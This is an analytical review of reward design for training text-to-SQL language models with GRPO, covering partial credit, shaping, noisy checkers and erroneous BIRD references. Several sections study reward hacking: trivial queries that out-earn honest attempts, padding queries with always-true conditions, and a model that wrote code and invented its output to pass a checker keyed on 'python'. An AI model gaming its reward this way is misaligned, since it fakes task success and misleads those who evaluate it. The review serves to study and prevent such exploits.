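If a model has probability *p* of writing a matching query and samples *G* queries for a question, the chance that all of them fail, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from, is (1 − *p*)<sup>G</sup>. At a 5% success rate, this happens in 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of sixteen. At 1%, it happens in 85% of groups of sixteen.

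An all-or-nothing reward also gives every failed query the same score. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query that joins its tables correctly but filters on 'Female' when the database stores 'F'. It earns 0, the same as a query that is entirely wrong.

### The main designs

Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 uses very little partial credit. Yao and colleagues define its reward as

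$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the rows match those of the reference query} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the query runs but the rows differ} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

According to one summary of rival systems, the reward in SQL-R1 (Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines execution and syntax with terms for the response's format and length.

Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, went further and added up six terms:

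$$R = 3E + 2J + S + L + N + F$$

| Term | What earns the credit |
|---|---|
| *E*, execution | 1 if the rows match |
| *J*, judge | A language model's rating of a failed query against the reference, from 0 to 1; automatically 1 if the rows match |
| *S*, syntax | 1 if the query is valid and runs |
| *L*, schema | Overlap between the tables and columns in the two queries |
| *N*, n-grams | Overlap between the pairs of adjacent words in the two queries |
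| *F*, format | 1 if the response puts its reasoning and answer inside the required tags |

Both overlaps are Jaccard similarities, which divide the number of items the two queries share by the number that appear in either.

For Think2SQL, Papicchio and colleagues compare the returned tables instead of the text. Let *T* be the reference query's result and *T̂* the model's. Their three measures are cell precision, cell recall and a comparison of row counts:

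$$\text{CP} = \frac{|\text{cells}(T) \cap \text{cells}(\hat{T})|}{|\text{cells}(\hat{T})|}, \quad \text{CR} = \frac{|\text{cells}(T) \cap \text{cells}(\hat{T})|}{|\text{cells}(T)|}, \quad \text{TC} = \min\left(\frac{|T|}{|\hat{T}|}, \frac{|\hat{T}|}{|T|}\right)$$

If the question asks for players' names and the model returns names and surnames, precision is 0.5 while the other two measures are 1. If the model omits DISTINCT and returns Leeds twice and York once, precision and recall are both 1, but the row-count measure falls to 2/3. The three combine into a quality score *Q*, which then passes through a gate:

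$$R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the query does not run} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it runs, } Q \le 0.1 \text{ and the format is right} \\ Q & \text{if it runs and } Q > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

A reward that compares query results gives a correct query full credit however it is worded. But a reward based on cell precision, cell recall and row count ignores which cells belong to the same row. Suppose the reference query returns (Ana, Leeds) and (Ben, York), and a query with a faulty join returns (Ana, York) and (Ben, Leeds). All three scores equal 1, so the faulty query earns full reward, although an ordinary execution match would reject it.

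Weng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Reward-SQL*, replace execution entirely, because running every sampled query slows training down. They convert both queries into trees of database operations such as joins and filters. A trained network then turns each tree into a list of numbers, and the distance *d* between the two lists determines the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the query has a syntax error} \\ -0.6 & \text{if the conversion to a tree fails} \\ \max(0,\ 1 - d) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

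A learned network that decides the reward can distinguish "over 34" from "34 or over" even if nobody in the database is exactly 34, the example Weng and colleagues use against execution match. However, DeepSeek-AI had avoided learned reward models after seeing models exploit them. A second component gives credit during generation, each time the model finishes a named subquery whose operations match parts of the reference.

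*Progress-SQL* (2026) is more recent work in this line.

### What a tenth of a point is worth

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a bonus of 0.1 can have as much effect as a full point. If seven of eight queries crash and the eighth runs but returns the wrong rows, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get for returning the right rows.

The effect depends on what else is in the group, as this table shows for Arctic's reward under the standard GRPO formula.

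| Group of eight | Advantage of a match | Advantage of a wrong query that runs | Advantage of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 runs, 7 crash | none in group | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 7 run, 1 crashes | none in group | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 run | none in group | 0 | none in group |
| 1 matches, 3 run, 4 crash | +2.62 | −0.20 | −0.51 |

Once the group contains a correct query, training discourages queries that run but are wrong. When every query runs but none is correct, the bonus cancels out, leaving the reward as sparse as it would be without it. So a bonus for running teaches the model to write valid SQL and then mostly stops having an effect, which seems like a reasonable way for partial credit to work.

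It can still go wrong on hard questions, where a model might do better by playing safe. Suppose an honest attempt matches with probability *p* and crashes with probability *c*. Its average reward under Arctic's formula is *p* + 0.1(1 − *p* − *c*), whereas a trivial query that always runs and never answers the question earns 0.1. The trivial query comes out ahead when

$$p < \frac{c}{9}$$

If honest attempts crash 45% of the time, they must match the reference result more than 5% of the time to earn a higher average reward than a trivial query that always runs. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards favours the trivial query further, because groups with no correct answer then produce updates as large as groups with one.

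For a competent model, this threshold is very low. The 7-billion-parameter model that Pourreza and colleagues started from already wrote valid queries 93% of the time, so the trivial query would earn more reward on average only if a real attempt succeeded less than 1% of the time. Larger partial credits are riskier. In Think2SQL's reward, for example, any query that returns a single number gets full marks for row count on a counting question, even if the number is wrong.

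### When a wrong query outscores a correct one

Credit for resembling the reference has a different weakness, because SQL offers many ways to express the same request. Here are a reference query, a correct query that gives the table a short alias, and a wrong query that leaves out people aged exactly 34:

```sql
-- reference
SELECT name FROM users WHERE age >= 34
-- correct, written differently
SELECT u.name FROM users AS u WHERE u.age >= 34
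-- wrong
SELECT name FROM users WHERE age > 34
```

Splitting each query at the spaces gives the following overlaps between pairs of adjacent words. The last column uses an invented reward that weights execution at 25% and text overlap at 75%, and assumes the database contains somebody aged 34.

| Query | Shared pairs, out of all pairs | Overlap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
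| Correct, with alias | 2 of 14 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Wrong | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In this example, the wrong query scores higher than the correct one whenever execution has less than about 29% of the weight. This happens because the correct query loses credit for a harmless alias, while the wrong one changes only one symbol.

Pourreza and colleagues chose their weights to rule this out. A correct query in the right format earns at least 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 points from execution, judge, syntax and format, before any credit for overlap. A wrong query can earn at most 6. With these weights, the alias query above scores 8.14 and the wrong one at most 5.56. The guarantee assumes that the judge's rating stops at 1, as it does in their pseudo-code. But the prompt asks the judge for a score of up to 2, and if the code multiplied that score by the judge's weight of 2, a wrong query could reach 8 and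 outscore some correct ones.

Even with the guarantee, some correct queries earn a higher reward than others. A copy of the reference scores 9, so the alias lowers the score by 0.86 points. When every query in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in ways like this, and the update pushes the model towards the annotator's wording. Pourreza and colleagues keep this push small by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. With the division, it would be as strong as the push towards correct answers in other groups.

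### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a known way to add reward without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that the optimal policies stay the same if the extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ has the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and the potential Φ can be any function that rates how promising a state looks. The result is called potential-based shaping. It works because the bonuses cancel. With no discounting (γ = 1), the extra reward over a whole attempt with states *s*<sub>0</sub>, …, *s*<sub>T</sub> is

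$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every attempt begins from the same state, and the theorem requires all finished attempts to have a potential of zero. The bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) whatever the model does. A promising move can earn a bonus early, but later steps cancel it.

For a model writing SQL, each token is a step and the finished query is the final state. Partial credit for the finished query is never subtracted, so a query that runs ends with 0.1 more than one that crashes. The theorem does not apply because the total credit depends on what the model wrote. The stepwise reward in Graph-Reward-SQL looks closer to the required form, since it credits each newly matched part as the model writes. But queries that match more still receive more credit in total, and nothing cancels the difference at the end.

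Partial credit isn't necessarily harmful without this guarantee. If every correct query outscores every wrong one, a model that always wrote the highest-scoring query would still always be correct. But partial credit can change the ranking of models that make mistakes, as every model does during training. Suppose a model writes a correct query on 5% of attempts and one that crashes on the rest, for an average reward of 0.05 under Arctic's formula. Switching to a trivial query that always runs would double its reward and reduce its accuracy to zero, which is a hack under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

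### What the training runs found

Yao and colleagues report that finer-grained rewards made models "lazy", but only in a single remark in a list of other observations. They give no figures or examples and don't describe the rewards that caused the behaviour. The trivial-query calculation above shows one way it could happen.

The models trained with the simple reward did very well. The largest reached 71.8% on the test set of BIRD, a benchmark of questions about large, realistic databases, and topped its leaderboard for single models. This is good evidence that a high score doesn't require elaborate partial credit. It doesn't show that the simple reward was better, because much else contributed to the score. Changing the prompt alone raised accuracy on BIRD's development set from 67.9% to 70.5%.

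Pourreza and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times on BIRD, adding terms to the reward.

| Reward | Execution accuracy, BIRD development set | Text overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.73% | 56.09% |
| Execution only | 62.32% | 57.62% |
| + syntax | 62.84% | 58.34% |
| + schema | 63.10% | 58.34% |
| + n-grams | 63.75% | 62.26% |
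| All terms, including the judge | 64.01% | 61.18% |

The execution reward alone produced about two-thirds of the total gain. The partial-credit terms together added 1.69 points, or about 26 of the 1,534 questions. Accuracy rises at every step, but each reward has only one accuracy figure, and each step adds between four and ten questions. Random variation between training runs could easily produce differences of that size.

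The n-gram step shows most clearly what a model learns from partial credit. Text overlap with the reference rose by 3.92 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.65. Pourreza and colleagues noticed that the model maximised the formatting rewards first and improved on the task later. This order is consistent with the formatting rewards either helping the model learn the task or distracting it.

The comparison changes both the information in the reward and its size. Adding terms raises the maximum reward from 3 to 9, and without division by the standard deviation, larger rewards count for more relative to the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Some of the improvement may come from the penalty's weaker relative effect. A fairer test would rescale each reward to the same spread.

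A run with the judge as its only reward reached 63.75%, the same as a run that combined execution, syntax, schema and n-gram rewards. The judge-only reward probably still used execution to identify correct queries, because the pseudo-code sets the judge's score to 1 when the rows match. The result is therefore weak evidence for dropping execution.

### Model size or the scaling of advantages?

Papicchio and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using about 20,000 GPU hours and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They concluded that small models need dense rewards, while larger models do well with sparse rewards. Their sparse reward gives 0.95 for a match and 0.05 for the right format. They also tested scaling the advantage by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO, normalising it across the whole training batch, and leaving it unscaled.

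| Model and scaling | Sparse reward | Gated dense reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, by group | 54.5% | 59.6% | +5.1 |
| 4B, by batch | 58.2% | 57.8% | −0.4 |
| 4B, none | 57.2% | 56.2% | −1.0 |
| 8B, by group | 55.5% | 57.8% | +2.3 |
| 8B, by batch | 58.8% | 56.8% | −2.0 |

These are accuracies on BIRD's development set. At both model sizes, the dense reward gives higher accuracy under group scaling and the sparse reward gives higher accuracy under batch scaling, though only slightly at 4B. The choice of scaling therefore matters at least as much as model size. Saying that small models need dense rewards is too strong, because the 4B model trained on the sparse reward with batch scaling came within 1.4 points of the best dense result.

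Papicchio and colleagues say sparse rewards gave a weak result under group scaling because training stalls when every query in a group earns the same reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because such groups produce no update with or without scaling, yet the sparse reward did 2.7 points better without it.

The 0.05 reward for format may be part of the answer. When none of the sixteen queries in a group match, only format can separate their rewards. If exactly one response is badly formatted, group scaling changes its advantage from −0.05 to −3.87, the same as if it had lost a full point. The supposedly sparse reward therefore becomes a strong format reward in the hardest groups. No run omits the format term, so this explanation is untested.

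The study also trained the 4B model with competing rewards, under group scaling. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model scored 64.5% with the sparse reward, 66.9% with SQL-R1's, 67.7% with Arctic's and 68.7% with the gated reward. Arctic's reward, which gives 0.1 for a query that runs, came with about three-quarters of the gated reward's improvement over the sparse reward. If this holds up in other runs, a bonus for queries that run can provide most of the benefit, and it is much harder to exploit than credit for matching cells.

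That condition matters because each configuration used the same fixed training seed. The small error bars come from sampling the finished models three times, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, changing the seed moved accuracy by up to seven points. The best 8B model here scored 58.8%, below the best 4B model at 59.6%, which hints at similar noise. Papicchio and colleagues also picked their best configurations using the BIRD development set, which favours lucky runs.

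At 14 billion parameters, the gated reward did worse than the alternatives, and the sparse reward with batch scaling reached 61.3%. Papicchio and colleagues suggest that larger models may exploit the 0.1 reward floor. This is plausible, but lower accuracy alone doesn't prove it. Showing reward hacking would require evidence that the training reward rose while accuracy fell, or examples of queries written only to get that minimum reward.

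In Graph-Reward-SQL, Weng and colleagues rank six rewards by the final performance of the trained models. Graph matching plus stepwise credit comes first, graph matching alone second and execution third. Their execution reward already included separate terms for syntax and runtime errors, so the ranking doesn't compare partial credit with none. It does suggest that comparing query structure can replace execution without an obvious loss of accuracy.

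Execution accuracy is also a limited measure for this question because it counts a wrong query as correct if it happens to return the right result. A reward that taught the model to write more such queries could look like an improvement.

### Reward Error Sensitivity

Nair and colleagues try to replace this trial and error with a calculation. For each type of mistake, such as an unnecessary join or a wrong filter, they ask how much the average reward differs between queries that contain it and queries that don't. If σ<sub>e</sub> is 1 when a query contains mistake *e* and 0 when it doesn't, the Reward Error Sensitivity of a reward *R* is

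$$\text{RES}(R, e) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \sigma_e = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \sigma_e = 0]\,\big|$$

If queries with a wrong filter earn 0.2 on average and the others earn 0.7, the reward's sensitivity to that mistake is the difference, 0.5. The Reward Blindness theorem covers the case where the sensitivity is zero, meaning both groups earn the same average reward. When the baseline is the average reward, both groups then have an average advantage of zero. Nair and colleagues conclude that training in this case does not systematically make the mistake rarer or more common.

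The proof splits the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, into a part from queries with the mistake and a part from queries without it. The average advantage in each part is zero. The last step is flawed because the gradient averages the product of each query's advantage and the direction that makes that query more likely. This product can have a non-zero average even when the advantage averages to zero.

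A model with five possible queries is enough to show this. It has one adjustable score per query, and its probabilities are the softmax of those scores. The last column gives the probabilities after one exact gradient step of size 1.

| Query | Unnecessary join? | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1 | 25% | 27.7% |
| B | No | 0 | 25% | 21.6% |
| C | Yes | 1 | 25% | 27.7% |
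| D | Yes | 0 | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| E | Yes | 0 | 12.5% | 11.5% |

Queries with and without the join both earn 0.5 on average, so the sensitivity is zero. But the gradient is not zero, and the update raises the share of queries with the join from 50% to 50.7%. This change is small but systematic, because the update moves each query's score in proportion to its probability and so suppresses two rare failures less than one common failure. Nair and colleagues allow for changes caused by correlations with other features that affect the reward. Such correlations are likely to be common in a language model, where all queries share the same parameters.

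They also claim that execution match has zero sensitivity to any mistake that leaves the output unchanged. This is true only if the mistake is unrelated to mistakes that do change the output. If 40% of queries with an unnecessary join return the correct output, compared with 60% of those without one, the sensitivity is 0.2 even if the join itself never changes a result. Training could then reduce unnecessary joins as a side effect of reducing other errors.

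The formula also discards the sign by taking an absolute value, so a reward that gives more to queries with a mistake can have the same sensitivity as one that gives less. Yet Nair and colleagues derive an approximation in which higher sensitivity always makes the mistake disappear faster. The sign is essential for judging partial credit, because the main worry is that a model can get more reward by making some mistakes.

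The simulation supports a narrower claim. It uses a policy with two adjustable probabilities, one for filter mistakes and one for join mistakes, and involves no SQL or language model. When join mistakes never affected the output, their rate was still 20% after 2,000 steps with execution reward, while the rate of filter mistakes fell to 0.4%. When 30% of join mistakes affected the output, their rate fell to 5.4% after 500 steps with execution reward, and to 2.1% with a reward that also used perfect mistake detectors. The simulation treats the two kinds of mistake as independent, so it omits the correlations that matter most in a real model.

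The list also includes "errors" that don't change a query's output, such as subqueries that could be simpler and GROUP BY used in place of DISTINCT. Whether to penalise these is a matter of speed or style.

Other items on the list are lucky passes, and the opening example may well be one. Its query joins the student table to enrolments and courses before counting female students, and its result matches that of a reference query that reads only the student table. If some students took two courses, a plain count after the join would count them twice. Testing the query on hidden copies of the database that include such students would catch this error without a detector for unnecessary joins.

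The estimates from real data come from four systems that prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nair and colleagues used published counts from SQLens, a set of 14 automatic detectors, to estimate that execution reward has a sensitivity of 0.52 to filter mistakes but only 0.08 to structural ones. None of these systems was trained with reinforcement learning, so, as Nair and colleagues acknowledge, the data don't show which mistakes survive training on a particular reward. They also report that the ranking they expected disappears when they include misused GROUP BY. Of the five mistakes they compared, execution reward was least sensitive to this one, and its count fell by 97.6% between the weakest system and the strongest.

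One proposal is to add detector scores to the reward while keeping at least half of the weight on execution, so that a correct query never scores below a wrong one because of a false alarm. As with the 0.1 bonus, GRPO can undo much of this protection. If all eight queries in a group are correct and a detector wrongly flags one, that query gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the deduction.

One of the proposed terms would also be easy to exploit. It measures the share of a query's conditions that return at least one row. A query with one useful condition and one that matches nothing scores 0.5, but adding eight conditions that are always true, such as 1 = 1, raises the score to 0.9 without changing the result. Nair and colleagues have not trained a language model on the proposed reward, so it is unknown whether a model would learn to do this.

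## How much harm do wrong reference answers and noisy checks do?

Hidden databases and partial credit both depend on the reference query being correct. The reference queries in BIRD, the benchmark used in most of the training runs above, are often wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the 498 BIRD development questions they reviewed, and in 62.8% of 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder benchmark.

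BIRD's training set is no better. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, had experts check about 2,500 randomly chosen training questions and found at least one error in 61.1%. The reference query was wrong in 52.1%, the question in 26.2%, and the accompanying note in 18.2%. (BIRD supplies these notes, called external knowledge, to explain how terms in the question map onto the database.)

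The two audits come from overlapping teams, and the rate depends on what counts as an error. Experts at Arcwise, a data company, had earlier found errors in only 32.3% of the same development questions. Jin and colleagues also count ambiguous questions as errors, though the reference queries for these are not always wrong.

The 52.1% figure matters most for training. Zhu, Choi and colleagues accepted a corrected query only if it returned a different result from the original query, so on about half of the training questions, a model that returned the corrected result would have received no reward under the original reference.

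### What a wrong reference rewards

One BIRD question asks how many of the users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes are male. With the join and the gender filter folded into one table for brevity, the original and corrected references look like this:

```sql
-- original reference
SELECT COUNT(tweet_id) FROM tweets_by_men WHERE likes > 10;

-- corrected reference
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT user_id) FROM tweets_by_men WHERE likes > 1000;
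```

The original reference query uses the wrong threshold and counts tweets instead of users. Suppose one man has two tweets, with 1,500 and 2,000 likes, and another has one tweet with 40 likes. The right answer is 1, but the original reference query returns 3, so a correct query gets no reward.

The two mistakes affect training differently. A model has no reason to guess a threshold of 10, so that error mostly produces groups in which every query fails and the model learns nothing. Models already make the mistake of leaving out DISTINCT, and when that is the only error in the reference, an otherwise correct query that also leaves it out earns full reward. Zhu, Choi and colleagues report that a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 test problems that needed it.

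The supplied note can also be wrong. Another question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12, and its note equates those grades with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. The reference query ranks schools by K-12 enrolment, so the reward favours following the note over the question.

These errors also affect the scores that researchers use to compare rewards. Jin and colleagues corrected 100 development questions and retested 16 open-source systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The rankings before and after correction correlated at only 0.32. Each of the 100 questions is worth a full point, so some of this reshuffling is chance. Still, the one- or two-point differences on BIRD between partial-credit rewards are even weaker evidence than they first appeared.

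### The effect of an imperfect check

Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the probability that a correct output passes the check, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the probability that a wrong one passes. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{correct}] = \text{TPR}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{wrong}] = \text{FPR}$$

Youden's index, *J* = TPR − FPR, is the difference between a check's true positive rate and its false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a check that ignores the output and flips a coin, even a biased one.

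Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a quarter of the model's outputs are correct, and the check passes 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones.

| | Perfect check | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
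| *J* | 1 | 0.7 |
| Outputs that earn reward | 25% | 37.5% |
| Standard deviation of rewards | 0.433 | 0.484 |
| Average advantage if correct | +1.73 | +1.08 |
| Average advantage if wrong | −0.58 | −0.36 |
| Gap in advantage | 2.31 | 1.45 |

The errors weaken the push towards correct outputs by 37%, but they don't reverse it.

Rad and colleagues then follow this push through training in a simplified model where each output is either good or bad. If *p* is the share of bad outputs and η the learning rate, *p* changes at the rate

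$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When *J* is positive, bad outputs eventually disappear, however noisy the check. Noise then affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". When *J* is zero, there is no systematic change, and when it is negative, bad outputs take over.

False negatives can still slow training severely. Without them, the share of bad outputs eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*², so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as long. With any false negatives, the share falls in proportion to 1/*t*, and the same reduction takes ten times as long. By this stage, most failing outputs are correct ones that the check rejected, which makes the few bad outputs harder to single out.

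Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with random errors in the reward. As predicted, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. But real runs stop before the theoretical endpoint. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at *J* = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did, compared with 20.8 for clean training. The noise therefore lowered the final score, and false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same *J*.

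### How much random noise can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP with deliberately corrupted test results. In their main experiment, they swapped all passes and failures for a whole group of outputs with probability *p*. Without noise, the model scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, but was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

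Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier version of these results, in which the best score with up to 15% noise stayed within two points of the best score from clean training. The revised version no longer claims a general threshold, which seems right, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

There is a simple reason why this kind of noise does little harm. Replacing each reward *r* with 1 − *r* reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. The average advantage is therefore

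$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. (This ignores clipping and a penalty for bad formatting that the noise left unchanged.)

At a noise rate of 10%, flipping individual outputs did more damage than flipping whole groups, although *J* is 0.8 in both cases. The best validation score was 0.864 with individual outputs flipped and 0.891 with whole groups flipped, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The 0.864 figure is based on two runs.

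Normalisation may explain much of this difference. Suppose all eight programs in a group are wrong. If the check results are inverted for the whole group, all eight pass, so their rewards stay equal and there is no update. If each result instead flips independently with probability 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong program passes. When exactly one passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. So even when errors are purely random, *J* does not fully determine how much harm they do.

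The harm also depends on the model. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, flipping the rewards for 40% of maths questions lowered one Qwen model's score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. *J* was still 0.4 in the Llama case, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

### When the check accepts the same wrong program every time

In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, the noise changes each time an exercise comes up. A wrong program that passes once will usually fail the next time, so the errors tend to average out. A real test suite with a missing case passes the same wrong programs every time, so its errors don't average out.

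Suppose a check passes every correct program and 10% of wrong outputs. If the errors are random, each wrong output has a 10% chance of passing. If the error is systematic, one particular wrong program, W, always passes and every other wrong program fails.

| Output | Share at the start | Average reward, random errors | Average reward, systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 1 | 1 |
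| Program W | 8% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Other wrong programs | 72% | 0.1 | 0 |

Both checks start with a *J* of 0.9. With random errors, training makes W less common, along with the other wrong programs. With the systematic error, W has the same advantage as a correct program, so both become more common. If they grow in proportion until the other programs disappear, every output earns full reward but only 20/28, or 71%, are correct. Every remaining wrong output passes, so *J* has fallen to zero even though the check has not changed.

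In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of checking errors on arithmetic training, where they could identify every mistake. They trained two small models, which started at about 20% accuracy, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and added various errors to an otherwise exact checker.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects at random | Slower learning |
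| Rejects answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning |
| Rejects answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one, on either side | Stalls early |
| Accepts close answers on one side only | Worse than accepting both sides |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

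The last two figures come from Gupta and Joshi's summary, which gives 85.6% for clean training. They also note that one model finished below clean training when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers, so slower learning sometimes left a lower score at the end of the 500 training steps.

The false rejections did less damage because the model could avoid them and still answer correctly. For example, when the checker rejected answers in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

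The two keywords had such different effects because of what came with them. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and mostly kept its correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote some code and then invented the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here *S*<sub>t</sub> is the set of outputs containing the trigger *t*, and *A*\* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. If 20% of all outputs are correct, a correct one has an advantage of about +2 and a wrong one about −0.5. The trigger's conditional advantage is then +0.5 if 40% of the outputs containing it are correct, and −0.25 if only 10% are.

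In further runs with three-word triggers, common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive value tended to stall learning. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappeared before the model could exploit them. Rare triggers with a positive value could still spread because the model learned them along with correct answers.

The initial error rate predicted final accuracy poorly. Accepting close answers on only one side of the true value produced fewer false positives at the start than accepting them on both sides, but led to lower final accuracy, probably because it trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

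Using the perfect checker once every ten steps largely rescued the runs that had stalled, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Training on wrong answers

A wrong reference answer causes the same error every time its question is checked. Suppose the reference omits a DISTINCT that the question needs, and 40% of the model's wrong queries make the same mistake. On that question, TPR is 0 and FPR is 0.4, so *J* is −0.4. If half of the questions are like this and the rest have a perfect check, the average *J* per question is still +0.3, even though half of the questions reward the mistake.

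Earlier work had reported that a model trained on entirely wrong answers to maths problems did nearly as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those answers and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were in fact correct. A model trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Training with even 10% wrong answers lowered scores by 1.5 points on average.

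The same base model had generated the wrong answers, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data, but its accuracy was lower.

Zhu and Kang then studied errors made by human annotators. They took 600 training questions from BIRD, corrected 372 of them, and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected version. On development questions that Arcwise had corrected, the models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. Both versions had the same number of questions, so this is strong evidence that the errors caused the lower scores.

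Correcting the reward for its average error rate did not help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, had proposed two such corrections. One of them can be written as

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If errors are random, this correction makes the average reward 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. But if the reference query omits DISTINCT, queries that omit it still score higher than correct ones, because the correction only shifts and rescales the reward. Zhu and Kang tested the other correction, which also assumes random errors. Models trained with it on the original BIRD data still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on clean data.

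### Do these results conflict?

Gupta and Joshi argue that the type of error explains most of the disagreement, which seems largely right. Plesner et al. and Rad et al. mainly studied random flips, whereas Zhu and Kang studied wrong answers that stay the same throughout training. The numbers also conflict less than the titles suggest, since a loss of 1.5 points from 10% wrong answers would be well within Plesner et al.'s uncertainty.

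However, Gupta and Joshi class Zhu and Kang's wrong answers as errors that a model cannot exploit, and say that such errors behave much like noise. That is hard to reconcile with a model earning 149% more reward on them. It is more useful to ask whether the model already tends to make the mistake that the check rewards. For example, a model will often leave out DISTINCT but rarely reproduce an arbitrary typing error.

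The type of error doesn't explain why the Llama model collapsed under the same random flips that the Qwen model tolerated. Most of the controlled studies used short maths or Python problems, so their tolerance figures may not carry over to SQL.

### Clean data compared with a better reward

Zhu, Choi and colleagues tried to repair both the data and the reward, with a corrected dataset called BIRD-Platinum and a training recipe called ReViSQL. Correcting the data took a lot of expert work. A language model reviewed each question first, and 90.6% of the errors it flagged were real, but it found only 24.5% of all errors. When human experts corrected the data, 16.2% of their first corrections failed a second expert's review.

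The clearest test of the data used Qwen3-235B, a 235-billion-parameter model, with an ordinary execution-match reward throughout. Training on BIRD-Platinum instead of the original training set raised accuracy by 16.1 and 11.0 points on two corrected versions of BIRD's development questions, and by 11.8 and 14.0 points on two versions of Spider 2, even though the original training set was 3.8 times larger.

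Execution match remained a problem even with correct references. Zhu, Choi and colleagues checked rewarded queries with VeriEQL, a program that tests whether two queries agree on every database up to a limited size. By this check, an average of 32.8% of the queries that earned reward while they trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, were not equivalent to the reference. This share did not fall as the model improved. In one case, the model averaged item prices instead of order totals, and passed because each of the customer's orders contained a single item.

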